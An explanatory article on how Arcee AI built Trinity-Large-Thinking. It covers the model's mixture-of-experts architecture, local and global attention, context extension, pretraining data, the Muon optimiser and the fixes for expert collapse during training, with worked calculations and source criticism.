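# Training Trinity-Large-Thinking: how Arcee AI turned a 400-billion-parameter model into a reasoning model for agents

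## What Trinity-Large-Thinking is and which documents describe it

Trinity-Large-Thinking is a large language model that the American company Arcee AI released on 1 April 2026. It has about 398 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It sends each piece of text through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, so it uses only about 13 billion parameters at a time. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Arcee built it mainly for agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps using other software. Its weights are open, which means anyone can download the parameters and run the model or train it further. At launch, they were available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

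Arcee had about 30 people at the time, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. Mark McQuade founded the company in 2023, and for two years it adapted other firms' open models, mostly from Meta and Mistral, to its customers' data. In a January 2026 interview with Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast about AI, McQuade said that Meta had drawn back from open models, the best remaining ones were increasingly Chinese, and many of Arcee's American customers would not use those. So in July 2025 the company decided to train its own models from scratch and put 65 to 70% of its capital into it. Its whole 2025 lineup cost about $20 million, including salaries, and by September 2026 investors valued the company at more than $1 billion, as Dina reported in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026).

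In the launch post, *Trinity-Large-Thinking* (Atkins, 2026), Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, explains that the team wanted a model that would be unusually good at powering the agents developers had begun to leave running around the clock. It also had to be cheap enough to run that way. The team did not expect to produce the best open coding model with the money and time it had.

### From predicting text to running an agent

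Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Arcee's vocabulary has 200,000 of them. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues measured in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) that one token covers just under five bytes of English web text, or about five characters.

Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts each next token in long stretches of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Trinity Large was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

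Those habits come from post-training, which for Trinity Large has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still practises predicting the next token, but now it learns to reproduce example responses or recordings of whole working sessions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a rule or a second model scores them, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the tasks, available tools and scoring rule together are called an environment. RL suits agents because people only need to be able to tell whether a session ended well, rather than write out a perfect forty-step session.

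Besides the answer itself, reasoning traces and tool calls are important outputs for an agent. A reasoning trace is the text in which the model works through the problem before answering. Trinity-Large-Thinking writes its trace between special tags so that software can separate it from the reply. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes for outside software, which runs a function and returns the result.

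The model card, which is the page that accompanies the downloadable files (Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*), contains a small worked example. A customer writes that she wants to cancel her subscription and gives her email address. The model has two tools: one looks up a customer by email, and the other cancels a subscription but requires a customer number, which the model does not yet have. The exchange then runs as follows:

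1. The model writes a reasoning trace and a call to the lookup tool, with the email address filled in.
2. The surrounding software runs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation: customer C2001, Jane Doe, an active Premium plan.
3. The software sends the whole history back to the model, which now calls the cancellation tool for C2001.
4. The software runs that too, and adds a message that the cancellation succeeded.
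5. The model receives the history a third time and writes a plain confirmation to the customer. This output contains no tool call, so the software stops.

This cycle of output, tool call and result is the agent loop. One short request took three passes through the model, and each pass depended on the one before. A wrong customer number at step 3 would have made the software cancel somebody else's plan. The risk of failure grows with the number of passes. If each pass had a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, a job of a hundred passes would finish without an error only about 37% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic, because real agents can sometimes notice an error and recover, but it shows why a model that is pleasant to chat with can still be a poor agent.

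### From AFM-4.5B to Thinking

Arcee's first model of its own, in July 2025, was AFM-4.5B, which has 4.5 billion parameters. It is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Atkins told Interconnects that the company immediately knew it wanted to build a very large model next. But the team had also learned from AFM-4.5B that a training run that looks complete on paper can still run into serious problems, so it first built a smaller model of the new, sparse kind.

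Trinity Mini has 26 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Arcee built Trinity Nano, which has 6 billion parameters with 1 billion active, because it had spare computing time and wanted to try a small model with many layers. According to Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity Nano Preview*, Arcee trained Nano on the AFM-4.5B dataset with more mathematics and code added. When Arcee released both models in December 2025, Trinity Large was already in training, and VentureBeat reported that it would launch in January.

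Arcee released an earlier version of the model, Trinity-Large-Preview, in an announcement that Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, dates to 27 January 2026. Preview is an instruct model that responds to requests directly, without a reasoning trace. Before the release, Atkins told Interconnects that it was called Preview because there was still a month of RL to do. The reasoning model came out nine weeks after Preview, and at launch Atkins described it as the product of two months spent improving and scaling the SFT and RL pipeline. Work on it had begun earlier than that suggests, since VentureBeat reported that the team was already working on a "current thinking model" the week Preview came out.

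Atkins presents Thinking as closing the gaps in Preview, with four improvements: tool calls over many turns, coherence across a long context, instruction following, and stable behaviour in long agent loops. In the subscription example, a model weak at tool calls might garble the cancellation request. One that became incoherent might lose track of the customer number it had just looked up, and one that followed instructions poorly might cancel without first asking for the confirmation the company's rules required.

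It is hard to tell how large these gaps were. VentureBeat reported that early users had found Preview shaky on multi-step instructions and sometimes "underwhelming" for agents, but it did not name the users. Atkins calls Thinking "far better" on these points but gives no before-and-after figures. Arcee already knew that Preview was unfinished. Sirovatka and colleagues write that pretraining had taken up most of the time on the computing cluster, which left room for only a light post-training phase.

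### The four checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training. Arcee has released four checkpoints of Trinity Large, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Checkpoint | Pretraining | Post-training | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | First 10 trillion tokens | None | Research, or post-training from a clean start |
| Trinity-Large-Base | All 17 trillion tokens | None | Foundation for further training |
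| Trinity-Large-Preview | As Base | Light SFT and a short RL stage | Chat, without a reasoning trace |
| Trinity-Large-Thinking | As Base | SFT and RL with reasoning traces, aimed at agents | Agents and tool use |

Base was trained on more than seven trillion more tokens than TrueBase. Late in pretraining, developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and shift the data towards better and more specialised text, often including some written as instructions and answers. TrueBase was saved before these changes, so researchers can use it to see what the model had learned from raw text alone. Few developers now release such a checkpoint. Base was saved after these changes and after context extension, which trains a model to handle longer inputs, but before any instruction tuning or RL, according to its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large Base*.

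The model cards list Base as the parent of both Preview and Thinking. By this account, Thinking was not made by training Preview further, although the technical report's statement that the next iteration will "build upon this foundation" could suggest that it was.

### The sources and their interests

The fullest document is the technical report of February 2026. Its authors come from Arcee, Prime Intellect (which managed the computing clusters) and DatologyAI (which prepared the pretraining text). All three companies have an interest in the model's reputation, but the report gives equations and settings and discloses failed early runs, so much of it is specific enough to check or reproduce. The report spends only about a page on post-training, and that page concerns Preview, which it describes as "a preliminary release rather than a fully post-trained model". Thinking did not yet exist as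 a product, but its model card still refers readers to this report for training details.

The two main documents on Thinking itself are the launch post and the model card. The launch post is an announcement that includes a price, a ranking, the model's purpose, the time spent and the number of chips, but not the datasets, the environments or the RL algorithm. The card gives precise instructions for running the model but only two lines on post-training. Those lines describe instruction tuning and agentic RL with long reasoning, on tool-calling sessions, multi-step agent tasks and reasoning chains. Arcee has edited the card since launch, and by September 2026 it listed a different licence, OpenMDW-1.1.

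The Interconnects interview, with McQuade, Atkins and the pretraining lead Varun Singh, is the frankest source on what the team was doing in January. Its host, Nathan Lambert, trains open models himself, campaigns for more American ones and calls his guests friends, so he was well informed and not adversarial. The guests spoke from memory. Atkins said that Muon, the optimiser they had used, takes a little more memory than the usual choice, and Singh corrected him, saying it takes less. The transcript is also machine-generated, and in one place a cluster of 2,048 chips appears as "twenty-two thousand forty-eight". For both reasons, numbers that appear only in the interview need some caution.

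NVIDIA, which makes the chips, has published a customer case study on Arcee. The study is undated, but it includes usage figures from Thinking's first three weeks, so it dates from late April 2026 at the earliest. It repeats the launch post's list of Preview's gaps almost word for word, so it adds no independent support for that list. DatologyAI has also published a case study, with the same benchmark results that Arcee published. Every account of how Arcee trained Thinking therefore comes from Arcee or from a company that sells to it.

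### What carries over from Preview to Thinking

Preview and Thinking share everything up to Base: the architecture, the tokeniser, the 17 trillion training tokens and the context extension. The technical report is good evidence on all of these. The two models' training differs after Base, so details of Preview's post-training can at most suggest how Thinking was post-trained.

The visible differences in post-training data and hardware between Preview and Thinking are large. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the card for the earlier model, lists 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning. Atkins told Interconnects that the post-training dataset for "Trinity Large" was 230 billion tokens, without saying which version he meant. Sirovatka and colleagues report that Preview's post-training ran on the same 2,048 B300 chips as pretraining, whereas the launch post for Thinking mentions 1,152 H100s,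 an older type.

Even statements from January may not describe Preview. In an interview just before Preview's release, Atkins said Trinity Large scored in the mid-eighties on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the technical report lists 24.36 for Preview. He was almost certainly quoting the unfinished reasoning model, since Lambert notes in his introduction that Arcee had shared scores for it. The interview's figures are therefore not a reliable guide to Preview, and they are not final for Thinking either.

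It is also unclear which software Arcee used to post-train Thinking. The team used prime-rl, a framework from Prime Intellect, for Preview's RL stage. In its case study, NVIDIA writes that its own NeMo libraries were used to post-train Thinking, but later mentions NeMo RL only for Nano and Mini. Arcee probably reused much of its January pipeline, because Atkins writes of "improving and scaling" it, but he does not specify which parts stayed the same.

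## The architecture: sparse experts and mixed local and global attention

All four Trinity Large checkpoints, including Thinking, share the design that Sirovatka and colleagues specify. The team chose its parts mainly to make the model cheap to train and run and to keep training stable. Stability mattered because they had little time or computing power to spare for failed runs.

### One token's path through the network

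Trinity Large is a transformer, the standard design for language models. For each token, the model looks up a list of 3,072 numbers, called a vector, and multiplies it by √3072, or about 55. The vector then passes through 60 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the token's vector on its own. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score for every entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

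In the first six layers, the feed-forward part is a single dense network, and every token uses all of it. Each of the other 54 layers replaces that network with 257 smaller ones called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. The other 256 are routed experts, and a small component called the router selects four of them for each token, with a new selection at each layer.

Sirovatka and colleagues put dense layers first to stabilise the early representations. *The Trinity Manifesto*, Arcee AI's December 2025 announcement of the smaller Trinity models, describes such layers as a common foundation that comes before the experts specialise. Using dense layers here makes little difference to the amount of computation, because each one holds about 113 million parameters and the five experts that a token uses in a later layer hold about 142 million between them.

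Large uses fewer, bigger experts per token than the smaller Mini model. It sends each token to 4 of 256 routed experts, which allows about 175 million combinations, while Mini uses 8 of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion. Sirovatka and colleagues gave up some of that variety for speed, since chips handle a few large matrix multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

### How the router picks four experts

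Write u for the token's vector as it enters the feed-forward part. Each routed expert i has a vector eᵢ of the same length, which the model learns during training. The router first gives each expert a score:

sᵢ = σ(u · eᵢ)

The dot product u · eᵢ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The router then adds a bias bᵢ to each score and keeps the four experts with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ. Each chosen expert receives a weight:

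gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the scores s of the four chosen experts)

The feed-forward part then outputs:

FFN_shared(u) + Σ gᵢ · FFNᵢ(u)

Here FFN stands for a feed-forward network, and the sum runs over the four chosen experts.

Suppose the four chosen experts have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The scores add up to 2.0, so the weights are 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The bias affects only which experts are chosen. An expert with a score of 0.25 and a bias of −0.10 has a total of 0.15, so the fourth place goes instead to the expert with a score of 0.20 and a bias of 0.02, which has a total of 0.22. That expert's weight is still calculated from its score of 0.20. During training, the software lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones, which keeps the load even without distorting the weights.

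Many earlier models of this type used softmax instead of the sigmoid. Softmax divides a fixed total among all the experts, so one expert's score can rise only if others fall. The sigmoid scores each expert separately, and Sirovatka and colleagues chose it because it keeps the router's raw scores more stable. Their settings also include a "route scale" of 2.448 that does not appear in their formulas. In models of this family, the software multiplies the normalised weights by such a factor, so the four weights sum to 2.448 instead of 1 and the routed experts contribute more relative to the shared one.

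Because expert selection has a sharp cut-off, a tiny rounding difference can swap one expert for another when two are nearly tied for fourth place. This causes problems in reinforcement learning when separate programs generate and score the same text.

### Attention and the parts that keep it stable

Attention is the only place where information moves from one token to another. The layer multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to produce queries, keys and values. Roughly speaking, a query represents what the current token needs, a key represents what an earlier token has to offer, and a value is the content that the layer passes on. For the token at position t, the weight on an earlier position s is:

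α(t, s) = softmax over s of (q_t · k_s / √128)

The softmax makes the weights over all permitted positions add up to 1. The result is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The model does this in 48 parallel attention heads, each with queries of 128 numbers.

Sirovatka and colleagues made three changes to this basic scheme. The first is grouped-query attention, in which the 48 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, six heads to a set. As the model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Sharing cuts this cache to a sixth of its size, and earlier work found that quality stays roughly the same.

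They also normalise the queries and keys with RMSNorm before multiplying them. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so that a typical entry has size 1, and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. Without it, the products of queries and keys can grow during training until the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token. This was a particular concern because Arcee trained with Muon, an optimiser that other teams had found more prone to this growth than the usual AdamW. When the learned factors are 1, a normalised query and key each have length √128, so their product is at most 128. It is divided by √128 before entering the softmax, which limits it to about 11.3. The learned factors can shift this limit, but they change slowly.

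The remaining change is a gate on the output of attention. Because the weights have to add up to 1, a head that finds nothing relevant must still put its weight somewhere. Models often put it on the first token of the text, which then becomes an "attention sink". In Trinity Large, the layer multiplies every number in the attention output by a gate value between 0 and 1:

gated output = attention output × σ(W_G x)

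Here x is the token's vector and W_G is a learned matrix, so the model can reduce a head's output when that output isn't useful. Sirovatka and colleagues took the gate from research on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. That research had linked the gate to fewer attention sinks and better results on long texts. The gate also appeared to reduce sudden jumps in the training loss, which they give as a key reason for adopting it.

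A further safeguard surrounds both the attention part and the feed-forward part of every layer. Sirovatka and colleagues use a "sandwich norm", which normalises a part's input and also its output:

y = x + Norm₂(M(Norm₁(x)))

M is the attention or feed-forward part. At the start of training, the learned factors in Norm₂ equal 1/√60, or about 0.13, because the model has 60 layers. Arcee writes in the manifesto that this scaling is meant to keep training stable at depth, and a rough calculation shows how. The 60 layers make 120 additions to the running total. If the additions were independent and each had a typical size of 1, their sum would have a typical size of √120, or about 11. With the scaling, it would be √(120/60), or about 1.4, whatever the number of layers.

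### Counting the parameters

The technical report and a configuration file for Base on Hugging Face, where Arcee publishes its weights, give enough settings to count every parameter. The file lists a vocabulary of 200,192 entries, where the report gives a round 200,000, and shows that the input and output tables are separate. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* also gives 200,192 as the default vocabulary size for this architecture.

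Each expert has three matrices. The first two each transform the incoming vector. The network passes one of the results through a smooth function, multiplies it by the other, and applies the third matrix to produce the output. In Large, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, so one expert has about 28.3 million parameters. The attention part of a layer has about 62.9 million: 18.9 million each for the queries, the gate and the output, and 3.1 million each for the keys and the values.

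| Part | Calculation | All parameters (billions) | Used for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 54 layers × 256 × 28.3 million | 391.38 | 6.12 |
| Shared experts | 54 layers × 28.3 million | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Routers | 54 layers × 256 × 3,072 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Dense feed-forward networks | 6 layers × 3 × 3,072 × 12,288 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Attention | 60 layers × 62.9 million | 3.77 | 3.77 |
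| Input and output tables | 2 × 200,192 × 3,072 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Total | | 398.63 | 13.37 |

Each token uses only one row of the input table, so a stricter count of active parameters is 12.8 billion. Arcee's figure of about 13 billion is right by either count.

The normalisation factors and router biases add another 769,536 parameters, bringing the total to 398,635,286,016. This is exactly the number that haimaker.ai, which sells access to the model, lists for Thinking. The match resolves two ambiguities in Arcee's documents. Thinking's model card lists "256 (1 shared)" experts, which could mean 255 routed experts and one shared, but the total is right only with 256 routed experts and a separate shared one. Sirovatka and colleagues define the size of an attention head as the vector's length divided by the number of query heads. That would give 64 for Large, but their own settings list 128,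 which fits the parameter count.

In the manifesto, Arcee AI announced Large as a model of 420 billion parameters. The team had planned three dense layers but went to six when early training runs became unstable. This probably explains why the model shrank, since replacing a layer of experts with a dense one removes about 7.2 billion parameters. With three dense layers, the model would have had 420.1 billion.

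Arcee describes the model's sparsity as 1.56%, which is the share of routed experts that each token uses (4 of 256). Each token uses about 3.3% of the parameters, or 13 billion of 398 billion. The parameter share is higher because attention, the shared experts, the dense layers and the vocabulary tables run for every token. Routed experts hold 98% of all the parameters but supply less than half of the active ones. VentureBeat confused the two percentages when it reported that only 1.56% of the parameters, "13B", are active at a time, but 1.56% of 400 billion would be about 6 billion. VentureBeat also located the sparsity in the attention mechanism, when it is in the feed-forward parts.

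The share of experts used is still useful for comparing how selective routers are. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*, an article on the model from an AI news site, gives this share as 3.13% for DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2, 6.25% for Qwen3-235B and 0.78% for Llama 4 Maverick. Trinity Large was therefore unusually sparse among large open models, though Llama 4 Maverick was sparser.

Sparsity reduces computation but not memory use. The next token might need any of the experts, so all 398 billion parameters have to be in memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up about 797 GB.

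### Three local layers for every global one

The attention cache also has to fit into memory, and it grows with the length of the text. Trinity Large limits this growth by using two kinds of attention layer. In a local layer, a token can attend only to itself and the 4,095 tokens before it, about 20,000 characters of English. In a global layer, it can attend to all earlier tokens. The model's 60 layers repeat a pattern of three local layers followed by one global layer, for a total of 45 local layers and 15 global ones.

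Local layers use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the product of a query and a key reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Global layers have no position embeddings. They can still use word order because the vectors they receive already contain position information from the local layers, and because no token can attend to a later one.

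For each token, a layer caches 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, which take up 4,096 bytes at two bytes per number. With a context of 262,144 tokens, one global layer therefore needs 1.07 GB, and the 15 global layers need 16.1 GB. A local layer can discard keys and values from before its window, so it never needs more than 17 MB, and the 45 local layers together need about 0.75 GB. The whole cache takes up about 17 GB. It would take up about 64 GB if all 60 layers were global, and about 387 GB if the model also didn't use grouped-query attention.

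This matters a lot for agents because an agent's history grows with every tool result and reasoning trace. The subscription request in the model card needs only a few hundred tokens, but a coding agent that reads source files and test logs can collect hundreds of thousands. The company running the model has to either keep a separate cache for each active session or reprocess the entire history at each step.

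The default set-up in *arcee-ai/Trinity-Large-Thinking*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its open-source serving software, is eight NVIDIA H200 chips at 16-bit precision. Each H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight have 1,128 GB, and about 330 GB remains once the weights are loaded. That is enough for at most 19 full-length sessions with the actual design, but only five if every layer were global, and in practice fewer because the software needs some working memory. The smaller cache also makes the model faster, because the chips must read a session's entire cache to write a single token at the end of a full context, and reading 17 GB takes much less time than reading 64 GB.

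The global layers compare every token with every earlier one, so their computation still grows with the square of the text's length. Because only 15 layers are global, the total for a very long text is about a quarter of what it would be if every layer were. Neurohive overstates the benefit when it writes that the scheme handles long contexts without quadratic growth in computation.

### Extending the context to 256K tokens

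Sirovatka and colleagues trained Trinity Large on sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of pretraining, then on sequences 32 times as long, at 262,144 tokens (256K). They extended only the global layers and left the local windows at 4,096 tokens. In trial runs, they also tried adjusting the local layers, with several settings for the rotary embeddings, but the training loss then took much longer to recover. Raising the length in stages didn't help, so they went straight to the full length.

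The dataset for this phase contained about 117 billion tokens in 35.6 million documents. Part of it was a sample of the original pretraining text that favoured long documents, with the chance of inclusion rising from 1% to 90% at 128,000 tokens. The team added text extracted from PDFs, scientific papers, textbooks and whole code repositories joined into single documents. They found the repositories particularly valuable, both for handling long inputs and for understanding code that spans several files. They also included some instruction-style examples to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The average document was still only about 3,300 tokens, so much of the training at 256K must have used sequences packed with many separate documents.

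To judge each attempt quickly, the team used a retrieval test from RULER, a public set of long-context tasks. The model must retrieve one of several labelled items hidden in a long text, with the others as decoys. A score of 1 means the model always retrieves the right item.

| Model | Training length | Test length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, early attempt | 128K | 128K | 0.38 |
| Nano, early attempt | 256K | 128K | 0.548 |
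| Nano, final | 256K | 128K | 0.864 |
| Mini, final | 128K | 128K | 0.888 |
| Large | 256K | 256K | 0.994 |
| Large | 256K | 512K | 0.976 |
| Large | 256K | 1M | 0.42 |

Nano did better at 128K after training at twice that length, which matches what other teams had found. Better data and settings then raised its score much further. Large did well at its training length and, more surprisingly, at double that length. Sirovatka and colleagues credit this to gated attention and the mix of local and global layers, though they did not test the two separately. One plausible reason is that no layer has to handle distances between tokens that it did not handle in training, since local layers attend only to the most recent 4,096 tokens and global layers do not encode distance.

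The model does much worse at one million tokens, where it scored 0.42 and gave the wrong item more often than the right one. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that evaluations suggest the model "remains performant" at that length. Sirovatka and colleagues claim only that a later version could become strong at a million tokens.

The good retrieval scores at 256K and 512K do not show that the model can carry out a task of that length. Retrieval requires finding one statement whose wording closely matches the question, while an agent often has to combine several facts or work out which of them still holds. If a customer changes her plan early in a session and reverses the change an hour later, both statements are in the history, and the agent has to act on the later one. An agent may also have to obey a rule from its first instructions hundreds of steps later, when nothing in the latest message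 refers to it. Even at a score of 0.976, twenty independent lookups would all succeed only about 62% of the time.

Sirovatka and colleagues call the test a "proxy metric". They used it to choose between training set-ups, so they chose the final versions partly for doing well on it. They also ran it during context extension, before any post-training. Preview's later supervised fine-tuning used sequences of only 64K tokens, and the benchmarks on Thinking's model card do not include a long-context test. It is therefore unclear whether post-training weakened or improved Thinking's use of very long inputs.

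The advertised context length is longer than what users can get. The model card gives 512K as the context length after extension, but haimaker.ai and the cloud provider Vultr both offer Thinking with 262,144 tokens, and vLLM lists the same number. Arcee AI's documentation for Preview describes the model as supporting 512K, but the company hosted it at only 128K. The configuration file for Base sets the maximum number of positions at 262,144, and serving software normally takes its limit from that file, which probably explains the hosts' choice. The 262,144 limit is also safer because the model was trained at that length, while the only evidence for 512K is one retrieval test.

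### Speed on eight H200 chips

Sirovatka and colleagues compared the model's speed with that of other open models on a single machine with eight H200 chips, running every model in vLLM with weights compressed to 8 bits each. In the text of the report, they conclude only that the design performs strongly. According to Neurohive, the other models in Arcee's comparison were DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.5. Neurohive also repeats the company's claim that Trinity Large runs roughly two to three times as fast as models of similar size.

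That range is believable. By Sirovatka and colleagues' count, Trinity Large has about 2.5 times fewer active parameters than GLM-4.5, so it needs much less computation per token. But the advantage depends on the workload, and the report's text doesn't give the prompt lengths or the number of simultaneous requests. Long prompts favour Trinity because its cache is small. Serving many users together removes part of the benefit of sparsity, because their tokens go to different experts. If the router spread its choices evenly and independently, 64 tokens processed together would use nearly two-thirds of a layer's experts, and the chips would have to read them all from memory. They would still do less arithmetic than for a dense model.

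Thinking should run at a similar speed per token on the same hardware, but its reasoning traces add to the time a task takes. Speeds on Arcee's own service will also differ from those in the test because, according to Atkins, the company runs Thinking on Blackwell Ultra chips, a newer generation than the H200.

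## How the base model was pretrained and its experts kept in balance

For Trinity Large, DatologyAI built a new mix of 20 trillion tokens, split into three phases in a 13:4:3 ratio. Sirovatka and colleagues trained the model on 17 trillion of them and kept the same ratio, so the three phases used about 11 trillion, 3.4 trillion and just over 2.5 trillion tokens. From phase to phase, the share of general web text fell and the shares of code, mathematics and science rose. DatologyAI also chose better and more relevant documents within each category as training went on. The TrueBase checkpoint dates from the first phase.

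### Synthetic text

About two-fifths of the mix is synthetic, meaning a language model wrote it. Sirovatka and colleagues report that DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion of text in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. It had a model rephrase good existing documents, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers, explaining the subject more as a teacher would, or fitting the same facts into fewer words. The method for the web text builds on *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025).

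The rewriting was meant to condense the source while keeping its content. VentureBeat distinguishes this from synthetic data that trains a small model to talk like a larger one. It also reported that the rewriting helped the model reason over information instead of memorising exact wording, but cited no experiment.

Smaller models provide more direct evidence. In *Insights from Multilingual Curation* (2026), DatologyAI's team trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion randomly chosen tokens. In multilingual tests, they were competitive with strong public models trained with four to ten times as much computation. Trinity Large probably benefits less from the same text, because Arcee had to train its tokeniser before the multilingual part was ready. One token covers 1.26 characters of Korean, compared with 1.72 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the same Korean passage takes about 37%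 more tokens.

### Muon and the training schedule

Arcee used the Muon optimiser for the hidden layers and AdamW for the input and output tables. An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors on a batch of text into changes to the parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole, making it equally strong in every direction it covers so that a few directions don't dominate.

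Sirovatka and colleagues chose the Muon optimizer because it lets the model learn more from each token and works with larger batches. Atkins described it to Interconnects as one of the team's bigger bets. The Chinese lab Moonshot had just trained its very large Kimi model with Muon, so Arcee knew it could work at scale. But nobody had trained the same model with Adam for comparison.

Pretraining used very large batches, of about 101 million tokens each for the first 4.9 trillion tokens and 134 million after that, so it took only about 139,000 updates. The learning rate for Muon rose to 0.0008 over the first 2,000 updates and later fell to a tenth of that.

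### How the first runs failed

A mixture-of-experts model can end up with many experts that contribute little. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (Hou and Yurtsever, 2026) describes a rich-get-richer effect in which an expert that happens to receive more tokens early on gets more training, becomes more useful, and so attracts still more tokens. The neglected experts hardly learn, so their parameters are wasted.

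Sirovatka and colleagues tracked this with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − mean load) / mean load

It is 0 when all experts in a layer receive the same number of tokens, and 1 when the busiest expert receives twice the mean number. Its maximum in Trinity Large is 63, which it would reach if every token used the same expert.

The early runs looked healthy at first, and Atkins told Interconnects that their graphs resembled those of Mini and Nano. After around a trillion tokens, the routing drifted, MaxVio climbed suddenly and experts collapsed. The loss and benchmark scores stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues lowered the learning rate, then removed weight decay (a steady pull of parameters towards zero) from the normalisation factors, and also made the normalisation less sensitive to very small numbers. Each change helped for a while before the same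 failure returned. Atkins said this period lasted ten days.

With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

1. It adopted a new balancing method, SMEBU, which it had tested only briefly and at very small scale.
2. It went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the main matrix multiplications, which reduces rounding errors.
3. It added z-loss, a penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing too large.
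4. It added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, for sending the tokens of one sequence to the same few experts.
5. It raised the number of dense layers at the start of the network from three to six.
6. It stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents that happened to share their training sequence.

After these changes, MaxVio stopped climbing, the experts stayed in use, and the loss fell smoothly to the end, without spikes. But nobody knows which change was responsible. Finding out would take ablations, which are runs that leave out one change at a time, and Sirovatka and colleagues write that they had no time for them. VentureBeat credits SMEBU alone with solving the problem, but the evidence doesn't establish that.

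The technical report rules out one possible cause of the recovery, the z-loss, because a bug had set its weight to zero. The team later noticed that the output scores were still growing and turned the penalty on mid-training, at a hundredth of the planned weight because larger values destabilized the model. That stopped the growth, but the experts were already in balance by then.

Mini and Nano also provide some evidence, since both trained on 10 trillion tokens without loss spikes even though they used the older balancing rule, had only two dense layers and let tokens attend across documents. None of these three choices is therefore enough to cause a collapse in a smaller model that uses a larger share of its experts for each token. They could still have done harm in combination, or in Large, which is bigger and sparser.

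Muon may have contributed as well. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) trained small models, with 55 and 108 million active parameters, whose routing works much like Trinity's. In the smaller one, soon after the learning rate peaked, the busiest expert in the first expert layer received about four times its fair share of tokens under Muon, compared with 1.1 times under AdamW. A balancing penalty with the same weight as Arcee's reduced this overload but didn't remove it. The models had one dense layer before the expert layers, so a single dense layer isn't enough to prevent the overload either.

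However, Hernanz's imbalance appeared within the first thousand updates, whereas Trinity's experts looked balanced for a long time before they collapsed. A closer parallel is Laguna M.1, another large model that Hernanz discusses. In its preliminary runs with Muon, experts began to collapse after about 450 billion tokens, one layer after another, until training failed. Those runs left out a common way of rescaling Muon's updates to the size of AdamW's. Arcee left it out too and used a different adjustment. That choice can't fully explain Trinity's collapse, since Arcee's final run used the same adjustment and was stable.

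### SMEBU and the rule it replaced

To adjust the biases that steer the router's choice of experts, Mini and Nano used the standard rule, which DeepSeek made popular. After each update, the software compares nᵢ, the number of tokens that expert i received, with the mean n̄, and changes the bias by

Δbᵢ = γ · sign(n̄ − nᵢ)

The sign is +1 for an underused expert and −1 for an overused one, so every bias moves by the same amount γ, however large the imbalance is.

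Sirovatka and colleagues suspected that this was part of the problem. Suppose an expert needs a bias of 0.0202 to receive exactly its fair share of tokens, and γ is 0.0005. The bias can reach 0.0200 and 0.0205 but nothing in between, so it jumps back and forth, and tokens near the cut-off keep changing experts. The combined size of these jumps across a layer grows with the square root of the number of experts, so it is about 40% larger with Large's 256 experts than with Mini's 128.

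SMEBU stands for Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates. It replaces the fixed step with four operations:

1. **Measure the relative error.** The software calculates vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) / n̄, which doesn't depend on the batch size.
2. **Clamp it softly.** It calculates Δbᵢ = λ · tanh(κvᵢ). The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. The constant κ sets how soon it levels off, and λ sets the largest possible step.
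3. **Centre the changes.** It subtracts the layer's average change from each expert's change, so that the biases don't all drift up or down together.
4. **Apply momentum.** It updates a running average, mᵢ = βmᵢ + (1 − β)Δbᵢ, and adds mᵢ to the bias.

Arcee used λ = 0.0005, β = 0.5 and κ = 2. The table compares the two rules for two overused experts, before centring and momentum, with the same maximum step for both.

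| | Expert at twice the mean load | Expert 1% above the mean load |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error v | −1 | −0.01 |
| tanh(2v) | −0.964 | −0.020 |
| Change under SMEBU | −0.000482 | −0.000010 |
| Change under the sign rule | −0.000500 | −0.000500 |

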